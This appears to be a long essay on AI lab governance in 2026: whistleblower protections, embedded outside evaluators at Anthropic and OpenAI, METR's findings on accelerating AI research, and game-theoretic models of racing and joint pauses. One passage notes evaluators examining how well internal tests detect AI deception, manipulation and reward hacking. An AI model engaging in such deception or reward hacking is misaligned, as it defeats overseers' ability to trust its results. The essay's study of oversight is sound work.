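California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, adopts part of the second principle and little of the fourth. It protects an employee who tells the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable superior about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, roughly an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It also protects reports that a lab has broken the law's rules, which include a ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic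 risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a training team who found a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegality. SB 53 does not protect anyone who goes to a journalist.

European law goes further on that point. Since August 2026 the European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of its AI Act, and it protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. It also covers contractors and former staff. But it mostly benefits people who work in the EU, and the labs do most of their research in the United States and Britain.

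Anthropic's stock market listing incidentally added another protection, because American securities law forbids listed companies from punishing employees who report that investors have been misled. An employee who knows that the company overstates its safeguards might now be able to report this as misleading investors.

These laws work only if somebody wants to use them, and shared belief could make employees more or less willing to do so. An employee who thinks her lab is the world's best hope may keep quiet because a scandal would help a less careful rival. If she is more loyal to the goal than to the company, she may speak even if she stands to lose a great deal, as Kokotajlo was prepared to do. Neither the lab nor the public can know beforehand which kind of believer the lab has hired.

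### Examiners inside the building

An embedded evaluator is an outside examiner who works inside a lab with access close to an employee's. This arrangement depends less on an employee's courage. Amodei committed Anthropic to it on 12 September 2026, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic cannot publish everything about its safety work, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, but it can show the material to an evaluator who then publishes conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in a company they examine.

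Negotiations over what the evaluators could publish were difficult. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over publication because they feared exposing trade secrets, but that Anthropic later became more flexible. By 15 October six METR employees had Anthropic laptops, desks and roughly the same access as its risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models stayed off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions. METR may criticise these in public as long as it doesn't reveal what they conceal. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment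 risks.

Other evaluators at Anthropic get less information. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, has a narrow assignment and needs permission to publish. Evaluators in a middle tier will receive more information and be able to publish without approval.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound somewhat more independent than it is. Banks don't choose their inspectors and can't dismiss them, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and no law requires either company to keep them.

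OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Each has a limited task. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, for example, describes six weeks on site examining how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model earns a good score without doing what its trainers wanted).

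NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman's promise of "employee level" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Under Apollo's terms, assessors approached by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

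Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord of September and did not mention the pledge. (He was more pleased by OpenAI's later publication of data on its training losses.)

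The rule about unapproved employees seems the most damaging restriction, because an employee who has noticed a problem and is nervous about raising it is unlikely to approach an evaluator who must first tell her employer. Without informal conversations, evaluators also see mainly what the company thinks to show them, and a lab's worst problems may be ones its leaders have not thought of.

### What METR found at Anthropic

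METR's 2026 review at Anthropic gives the best idea so far of what such access can achieve. It began before Amodei made his pledge and was formally separate from it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the review from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from using AI in the research, and whether anything would soon slow it down.

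According to METR's description of the data, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, measures of computing power and training efficiency, headcounts, records of code written, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. It withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

METR's main measure was an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic's best scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing this against other evidence, METR estimated that overall progress was about twice as fast as before, though a true multiple near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

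The index figure depends a good deal on the method. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also advises caution because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real improvement, and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

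METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. On a simple reading, Anthropic progressed twice as fast as before, and would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. Researchers still directed the work and used the models mainly as assistants.

In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the strongest internal model gave a much higher estimate, saying it made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave this little weight because people had answered with little thought and because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The two figures need not conflict. If AI makes 55 per cent of a project 12 times faster and the rest, such as waiting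 for experiments to finish, takes as long as before, the whole project goes only about twice as fast.

METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but said its view had changed several times as it learned more and that it was not confident.

### What the redactions leave out

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The cuts included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which is probably the part a government would need most to work out how much time it has.

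McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining what drives the speed-up would give other companies "a roadmap for others to go faster". He also called the information commercially sensitive. Because either reason could justify the same redactions, outsiders can't tell how many Anthropic would have made for safety alone. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer, but he thinks the report was worth having despite them and supports Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the redacted material.

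METR's independence has limits. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from the labs, but it accepts free use of their models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports. It also needs the labs' goodwill to get access again. There is little sign that this has made it timid. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small and badly framed staff survey.

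Even with the redactions, outsiders learned something from the review that they could not have learned otherwise. Mowshowitz explains that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and had otherwise kept its old pace. The steady acceleration became clear only with the unreleased models, three of which Anthropic had finished training between July and October. Even informed observers had underestimated it, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The unreleased models also give some support to the suspicion that Anthropic had other work to do during its pretraining delay.

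METR found a smaller discrepancy in Anthropic's own reporting. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

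The public sentence was probably true, and Anthropic need not have meant to deceive anyone. Its staff interpreted an uncertain number in the more reassuring way and left out the doubt. Committed people may be especially prone to this because they know they take the danger seriously, which makes it easier to accept a reassuring reading from one another. An outsider with access to the private version caught the problem within three months.

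Shared belief doesn't replace outside checks, but it may make a lab more willing to accept them. Anthropic offered embedded evaluators first and has given them more freedom than OpenAI has. However, we can't tell from one comparison whether Anthropic acted out of conviction or to reassure investors before its listing, and OpenAI, whose staff probably agree less about AI risk, has let evaluators in as well. Both companies still decide how much an evaluator may see or publish. Amodei has since asked for a law that would require evaluators with "employee-like access", according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Such a law would matter most when a lab's staff sincerely believe that they have nothing to hide and that an inspection would only slow them down.

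## How belief in urgency turns racing into a duty

In the autumn of 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down while his own company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The reason could be hypocrisy, or it could be an argument that many conscientious people at the labs accept, which is roughly "someone will build it, we are more careful, so we must lead".

### The argument for leading

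The argument needs four premises to reach its conclusion.

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI soon, whether or not we do.
2. Whoever builds it first will have a large influence on how it turns out.
3. We would use that influence more carefully than whoever would lead in our place.
4. Our joining the race will not add more danger than our care removes.
5. Therefore we ought to lead.

People who make the argument usually leave out its premise about how much danger another competitor adds. Suppose (with invented figures) that a catastrophe has a 20 per cent chance if today's leader builds powerful AI first and a 10 per cent chance if a careful newcomer does. A newcomer with an even chance of overtaking the leader lowers the average risk to 15 per cent by joining. But if competition makes both companies hurry, and this adds 7 percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the average becomes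 22 per cent, and the newcomer would have done better to stay out.

Staff at any lab can say that AI is coming anyway, because the claim is about the world and not about themselves. Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic, quoted in The Week, complains that the most influential people at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all call AI progress unstoppable. The journalist Karen Hao argues in *Empire of AI* (2025) that this was untrue when OpenAI first acted on it. In her account, neither Silicon Valley nor China poured money into ever larger language models until ChatGPT showed that such models could sell. She probably goes too far, since Google had trained a language model three times the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 some months before ChatGPT appeared. But if OpenAI brought the boom forward by even two or three years, safety researchers lost time they would have liked to have.

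Any lab can also adopt the premise about influence, and Amodei extends it to countries. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with him that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination. He also asks why, if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances, anyone should assume that the United States will still control it. One could also ask why a lab that hopes to steer the future by building such AI first should expect to control it.

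Each lab can call itself the careful one if it chooses the measure. Anthropic's staff can point out that its founders left OpenAI over safety. Google DeepMind's staff can say that their founders worried about AGI before the other labs existed. Co-founder Shane Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in 2011. OpenAI's staff can cite its Charter's promise to help a careful rival that comes close to AGI first. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that openly published models would be safer than closed ones because more people could examine them and no single company would hold the power.

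If staff at each of four labs are 60 per cent sure that their lab is the most careful, their estimates add up to 240 per cent, when they should add up to 100. Most of them must be overconfident, but staff cannot tell from inside their own lab whether they are, and all four groups will still conclude that they have a duty to lead.

Anthropic told Fortune (2025) that Amodei "has never claimed that 'only Anthropic' can build safe and powerful AI". But the argument for racing requires only that Anthropic be better than the lab that would otherwise be ahead.

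It also works only if being careful is enough. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic looks great to people who believe the problems are hard but solvable with its methods. If the problems are much harder than that, he writes, things look grim for everyone. A more careful leader would then help little. In his reply to Amodei's November essay, he complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

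### From OpenAI's founding emails to Anthropic

Sam Altman made most of this argument to Elon Musk in an email in May 2015. He thought humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and wrote that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, with a nonprofit holding the technology on behalf of the world. Altman promised to support regulation, but he gave no reason to expect the new lab to be more careful than Google, and he didn't consider whether a rival project would make Google hurry.

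OpenAI started that December. Two months later, Musk wrote to his colleagues about salaries. He said that DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won. He wanted to offer whatever it took to hire the best people, so his distrust of a rival led directly to more spending on the race.

By September 2017 the founders had begun to suspect one another. Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and Greg Brockman, told Musk and Altman that OpenAI existed to prevent an AGI dictatorship and that the structure under discussion could let Musk become a dictator. Musk left the board in February 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. The founders' emails became public mainly through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and litigants choose what to publish, so the selection may exaggerate the part that suspicion played.

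Some of the people who later founded Anthropic acted on the same reasoning while at OpenAI. Hao reports that Amodei wanted to make the successor to the language model GPT-2 as large and as quickly as possible, but not to release it immediately. The lead was supposed to give OpenAI time to make the technology safe before anyone else had it. In June 2020 OpenAI began offering outside developers access to that successor, GPT-3. Hao writes that researchers at Google, DeepMind and Meta then pressed for resources to build their own.

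According to *Two Anthropics*, Anthropic was founded on a bet on being at the frontier and an expectation that competition over safety would lead rivals to raise their standards. It judges that the bet is doing fine but the expectation is not. Anthropic's staff wanted to be at the frontier without advancing it, but its fundraisers were less restrained. TechCrunch reported in April 2023 that the company was telling investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Anyone who believes this will eventually try to take the lead.

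### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and later led a team that built research infrastructure. He resigned in late summer 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off for Anthropic's existence. By his account, he then had hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media. He presents his conclusions in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), published on 26 November and updated on 1 December.

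He believes that Anthropic's founders were sincere, that the company selects for altruistic people, and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. His complaint is that believing Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good gives people an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromising on safety to stay at the frontier. He was disturbed by how much it took to get a decision that might let Anthropic fall behind.

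Zarkesh describes three stages in the company's strategy. At first Anthropic was unsure whether it should do capabilities research at all, meaning work that makes models more powerful. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Eventually it came to see progress towards RSI as desirable and not merely acceptable. Safety policies gave way too, he writes, and his examples are the dropped promise to pause and a reversal on "zero data retention", an arrangement under which Anthropic does not store what business customers send to its models. (Such records presumably help the company to spot misuse.)

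He finds Anthropic's net effect hard to defend. He thinks it sped up the race by pushing the frontier itself and by pressing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on RSI, and that it helped China through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. He worries even more about its "dogmatic and hawkish" opinions of its competitors and of China, which he says have hampered national and international cooperation.

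The letter explains why those opinions might persist. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it doesn't trust others to lead. The more charitably its staff judge Altman and OpenAI, the weaker that justification becomes, so the company has an incentive to keep judging them harshly. Individual employees have an incentive too. Zarkesh had been proud of his work and found it deeply unsettling to consider that it might have done harm. As competitors came to share more of Anthropic's concerns, he found that possibility harder to dismiss. He says he didn't see the full extent of his motivated reasoning until he had left, because the intelligent and well-meaning people around him shared his biases.

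He credits Anthropic with setting precedents for safety and transparency, publishing valuable alignment research, working with politicians on regulation, and doing an enormous amount to raise awareness of AI's risks. He also praises the sacrifices it recently made by letting in outside evaluators, delaying its next pretraining run, and moving capabilities researchers to safety work (more than 100 staff, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*). He thinks Anthropic can still do a great deal of good, and that justifying its existence no longer requires a low opinion of everyone else.

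Zarkesh is a well-placed witness for only part of this. He arrived three years after the founding, so he knows about the early doubts over capabilities research only secondhand. His view of the other labs improved while he was talking to their employees, who have their own reasons to think well of their employers. Still, his account of the incentive doesn't depend on his being right about OpenAI, because people can hold a correct but harsh judgement of a rival and still lose something by giving it up.

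Amodei had supplied an example the day before the letter appeared. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a repost of an Axios report, quotes him accusing rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". In his view, they repeat slogans about human control without building different products or taking the hard questions seriously. He was answering a report that people inside Anthropic expected humanity to hand some decisions over to AI, so he was under attack himself. He may also be right about the slogans. But the Axios report describes widespread concern among employees at both Anthropic and OpenAI that internal models are advancing too fast to release or keep training safely. This suggests the two staffs differ less than their leaders' remarks imply.

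### Bad behaviour by people with good motives

Psychologists have tested two ideas that resemble what Zarkesh describes, and the evidence for both is weaker than their fame suggests.

Moral licensing is the idea that people who have done something good feel freer to do something bad afterwards. In *Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners* (2009), Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin asked 46 students to write a story about themselves using words for positive, neutral or negative traits, and then invited them to give to charity. Students who wrote about positive traits gave $1.07 on average, compared with $2.71 for neutral traits and $5.30 for negative ones. If a lab's staff responded the same way, their pride in working for the responsible company might make the next compromise easier.

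With about 15 students in each group, the result could easily have been chance. In 2014, Irene Blanken and colleagues reported three failed attempts to reproduce findings from the 2009 work. Their 2015 meta-analysis of 91 studies nevertheless found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. An effect of that size would mean that about 62 per cent of people who had just done or recalled a good deed behaved worse than the average person who had not. But journals prefer positive results, which inflates such averages. In 2019, Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected for this with two methods, which gave 0.18 and −0.05. Moral licensing may exist, but it is too small or too doubtful to add much to the argument against committed labs.

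In *When Employees Do Bad Things for Good Reasons* (2011), Elizabeth Umphress and John Bingham describe something closer to a lab's situation. They call it "unethical pro-organizational behavior", which means breaking the law or widely held moral standards to help one's employer. An employee might hide a product's faults from customers or exaggerate the company's achievements. Unlike in ordinary corruption, the employee acts mainly for the organisation and may gain nothing.

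In two surveys of employees published in 2010, Umphress, Bingham and Marie Mitchell found that a strong bond with an employer did not reliably predict willingness to act unethically for it, except among employees who also believed strongly in repaying favours. In 2016 Mo Chen, Chao Chen and Oliver Sheldon found a more direct connection in surveys and an experiment with invented scenarios in China and the United States. People who identified with their organisation were more willing to act unethically for it because they had convinced themselves that the relevant moral standards did not apply, and the effect was stronger when they thought competition was fierce.

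The finding about competition fits Zarkesh's account well. But most of this research asks people what they do or would do, and people don't report such things reliably. Because the 2010 and 2016 findings differ, it's also unclear how much identification matters by itself. We can't infer from any of these results how often a lab's staff misbehave. The studies also concern loyalty to an employer, not to the goal the employer is meant to serve.

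### What distrust does to safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled how much damage mutual suspicion can do even if every lab is rational and fears a catastrophe. Each team gets a random level of capability, then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

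Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everybody knows everybody's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *Δ*.

1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *Δ*. Winning that way is worth just under *s* − *Δ* to it.
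2. If the runner-up lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*.
3. It therefore holds back as long as (1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − *Δ*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *Δ*/*e*.
4. The highest safety the leader can keep without inviting the runner-up to undercut it is *Δ*/*e*, or 1 if *Δ*/*e* is larger than 1.

Even if competitors' technology stays the same, a change in their opinion of one another can change the risk of disaster. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the risk is 80 per cent. With the same lead, the risk falls to 50 per cent at an enmity of 0.4 and to zero at an enmity of 0.2.

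A shared mission could raise or lower enmity. People at different labs who share the goal that AI should go well ought to have low enmity, because they would be fairly content with a rival's safe success. People who believe only their own lab can be trusted have high enmity, even though they may care about humanity just as much. So the incentive Zarkesh describes, if real, makes the race more dangerous without making anyone less altruistic.

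Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same level of enmity, but their derivation uses only the runner-up's. A leader can therefore be careful if its nearest rival trusts it. If Anthropic is ahead, the attitude of OpenAI's staff toward Anthropic matters most. Anthropic's contempt for OpenAI does the most harm when Anthropic is behind.

Their most surprising result is about information. Suppose no team knows any capability, including its own, and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by about the same amount, and it gains *es* from each defeat it turns into a victory. But it also loses safety in the races it would have won anyway, which are one in *n* if there are *n* teams. The gain and loss balance when *es* = 1/*n*, so safety is 1/(*ne*), again with a maximum of 1. If every team knows every capability,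 safety depends on the capability gap between the top two teams, which averages 1/(*n* + 1). The table gives the average risk of disaster for an enmity of 1.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Everybody knows every capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 4 | 75% | 80% |

Risk rises with each added team, which weakens the case for improving the race by founding another careful lab. Risk is also higher when teams know how far ahead or behind they are, because a runner-up then knows exactly how much safety it has to give up to win.

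More information does not always mean more danger, although Armstrong and colleagues summarise the result that way. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, the same assumptions give an average risk of 0 if neither team knows any capabilities, 56 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. Real labs are probably closest to the second case, because they know their own unreleased models and have to guess at their rivals'. Openness might make such labs safer.

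The model simplifies competition between labs to one race with one winner and a single decision about safety. Each unit of safety reduces speed by the same amount, whereas labs' executives argue that some safety work makes models more useful. All teams also agree about how dangerous their choices are, so the model can't represent a lab that thinks it is safer than it is. The percentages are useful for comparing cases but shouldn't be read as forecasts.

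Later models relax some earlier assumptions. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and colleagues let competitors choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development and copy whichever strategy does well. If a competitor can achieve supremacy quickly, those who ignore safety win the race, which may harm society. If the race is long, society would gain from more risk-taking under some conditions. So a belief that AGI is near could matter as much as distrust does. Han and colleagues point out that even a mistaken belief can have these effects, because people act on it.

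In 2022, Robert Trager and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, modelled the trade-off between safety and performance. They found that a discovery that makes AI safer can sometimes increase the total risk, because developers may respond by building more powerful systems, as a driver with better brakes might drive faster. The finding matters for Amodei's defence of his company, which relies partly on giving such discoveries away.

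### The race to the top

Amodei replies that a leading lab changes how its rivals behave. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he presents Anthropic as a middle way between leaving AI to authoritarian powers and building it recklessly. The company set out to show that a lab can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that labs would compete on safety. He calls this a "race to the top" and insisted in November that it does not mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI".

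He describes three ways it should work. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices attract talented people, which pushes other employers to adopt similar practices. Detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry. If these effects are strong enough, Anthropic lowers the risk from every company's models, not just its own, which would supply the missing premise in the argument for leading.

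Amodei also concedes the main objection. He writes that being ahead gives a company more force to pull others up, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has tried to navigate this tension for six years and has made many mistakes, but he points to costly choices such as delaying Mythos. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Amodei puts the delay at four months.

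Anthropic's statements vary on how far ahead a lab must be for the race to the top to work. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Afterwards Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". When Nathan Calvin criticised the remark in October, Amodei told him that the race to the top was "hugely more effective" for a company at the frontier. By the end of November he had softened this claim, writing in a footnote to his second essay that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, just not quite as powerfully.

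If the footnote is right, the remark was wrong, and so is any argument that Anthropic must lead because a follower can do nothing for safety. The three mechanisms depend on having a lead to different degrees. A lab of any size can publish a technique or an analysis of risk. To attract talent, a lab needs to be a desirable employer, which takes money and interesting models, but perhaps not the best ones. In Armstrong's model, a follower has even more influence, because the second-place team determines how much safety the leader can maintain without losing its lead.

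Safety techniques do spread between labs. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published a method for training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. They meant it partly as safety research, and nearly every major lab now uses some version of it. It made language models more polite and less likely to help with obvious crimes. It also made them pleasant enough to sell, and ChatGPT relied on it, so the best example of a widely adopted safety technique also sped up the race.

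The evidence that labs copy each other's safety policies is mixed. Anthropic published its RSP in September 2023. OpenAI followed with a comparable framework that December and Google DeepMind the next May, which looks like copying. But the idea came largely from an outside group, ARC Evals (now METR), and by May 2024 governments were asking for such policies too. That month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish them. Meta published its own in February 2025, days before the next summit, so it may have been keeping that promise rather than following Anthropic.

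Labs can copy a weaker rule as easily as a stronger one. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Ten months later Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and gave competition as a reason. Duffy and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, report that Anthropic said it had hoped its original policy would encourage other companies to introduce similar ones, and that it now suggested this hadn't happened. That fits awkwardly with Amodei's claim, nine months later, that his company's record validated the strategy. The two statements could both be true if rivals adopted policies that were less strict than Anthropic's.

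Embedded evaluators are better evidence for his view. Altman promised at once to match Anthropic's commitment, and within three weeks the White House accord had endorsed outside auditors. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, describes this as a reversal for an administration that had distrusted such groups, and notes that the accord suggests its recommendations might later become law. Anthropic's example probably helped, as did public anger at the summer's hacks and an approaching election, with more than seven in ten voters saying they preferred candidates who favoured stricter rules. The programme OpenAI eventually set up was narrower than Altman had promised, so here too a rival adopted the practice in a weaker form.

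In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei about the danger of a race to the bottom, but doubts that a company in Anthropic's position should be leading by example. Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and was preparing to tell investors about a potential market of more than $30 trillion. Karpf would rather have regulation than let the industry police itself. This is a sound objection to trusting Amodei with the decision, but it doesn't show that his proposals are wrong.

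Zarkesh raises a different doubt, arguing that Anthropic's example may have little influence on other labs unless the labs trust and communicate with each other (EconoTimes, *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs*, 2026). Amodei compares the race to the top to Adam Smith's invisible hand, which doesn't require trust. This mechanism may be enough to make a company hire a safety team, since the company can see what recruits want. It is less likely to make a company slow down, because the company would first have to believe that the others were slowing down too.

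OpenAI set its own example in late 2026 by publishing the "perplexity" of its base models over time, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that this shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands but that shared safety measures are more urgent. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who had lost faith in OpenAI, thanked the company and said this was more than Anthropic had shared. Zarkesh calls the disclosure a "true olive branch" but allows that OpenAI may expect to benefit if others adopt the measure.

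In Armstrong's model, telling a distrustful rival how close it is can make the race more dangerous. But the model holds enmity fixed, and a conciliatory gesture is meant to reduce it. With a lead of 0.2, lowering the runner-up's enmity from 0.4 to 0.2 would cut the risk from 50 per cent to zero. The gesture would fail if its recipients had reason to think the worst of the sender.

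## Whether labs with similar convictions can pause together

By the autumn of 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had both said publicly that the industry should slow down. At the start of December the two companies still had no agreement on how to do it, and each had held back only on its own. The executives may not have meant what they said, but even labs that sincerely want to slow down can fail to if neither is sure enough that the other will slow down too.

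### How fear of catastrophe changes the game

Suppose two labs must each decide whether to pause without knowing what the other will do. The table uses invented numbers to show how much one lab values each outcome. The other lab's values are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **This lab pauses** | 4 | 0 |
| **This lab races** | 3 | 2 |

A lab that cared only about winning might value racing alone at 5 instead of 3. It would then do better to race whether its rival paused (5 instead of 4) or raced (2 instead of 0). Two such labs would both race and get 2 each, though a joint pause would have given each of them 4. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

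Labs that fear a catastrophe see less value in racing while others pause, because they might win with a system they can't control. If two labs both prefer a joint pause to a solitary lead, neither is tempted to break a pause it expects the other to keep. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if all of them stay at their posts. The pause can still fail if one lab races because it expects the other to.

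How sure does a lab have to be? Let *q* be the probability that its rival pauses.

1. Pausing is worth 4*q* + 0(1 − *q*) = 4*q*.
2. Racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q*.
3. Pausing is at least as good when 4*q* ≥ 2 + *q*, which means *q* ≥ 2/3.

A lab that thinks there is a 60 per cent chance its rival will pause expects a payoff of 2.4 from pausing and 2.6 from racing. It will therefore race, even though it wants a joint pause and thinks its rival will probably pause.

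Two commenters on StanislavKrym's post about Anthropic's pretraining delay effectively disagreed about Anthropic's incentives. One defended the company's position, which he paraphrased as asking everyone to slow down but refusing to stop alone. He argued that stopping alone is a bad bet if AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well when Anthropic hurries and 60 per cent when somebody else does. The other guessed that Amodei puts the risk of disaster very low, perhaps under 1 per cent, if Anthropic reaches superintelligence first. Someone who believed that might well prefer racing alone to a joint pause, and so be tempted to break one. A shared fear of AI therefore turns the race into a problem of trust only among people who also fear what their own lab might build.

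### Verification and distrust

Inspection can give a rival reason to keep a pause that it would otherwise break. Suppose a lab thinks its rival is equally likely to have the preferences in the table or to value racing alone at 5. The second, greedier type would break an unverified pause, so *q* is only one half and the lab races. Now add an inspector who catches a cheat with probability *d* before it gains anything, and suppose both labs race if a cheat is caught. Cheating is then worth 5(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, or 5 − 3*d*, to the greedy rival, while keeping the pause is worth 4. If *d* is more than one third, even the greedy rival does better by keeping a pause that it expects the other lab to keep, so an inspector can be useful despite missing most violations.

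Inspection also makes misplaced trust less harmful, because a lab that learns early of a violation can start training again. If this raises the value of pausing alone from 0 to 1.5, the lab needs only a one-in-three chance that its rival will pause too for pausing to be worthwhile. Embedded evaluators could carry out these inspections, although Anthropic and OpenAI still decide how much the evaluators see.

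Distrust makes a joint pause less likely in two ways. A lab with a low opinion of its rival expects it to cheat, and also thinks a world led by that rival would be worse. If the lab values pausing alone at −4, it will pause only if it is at least 86 per cent sure that its rival will pause too. This is one reason to worry about the harsh view of competitors that Zarkesh described at Anthropic.

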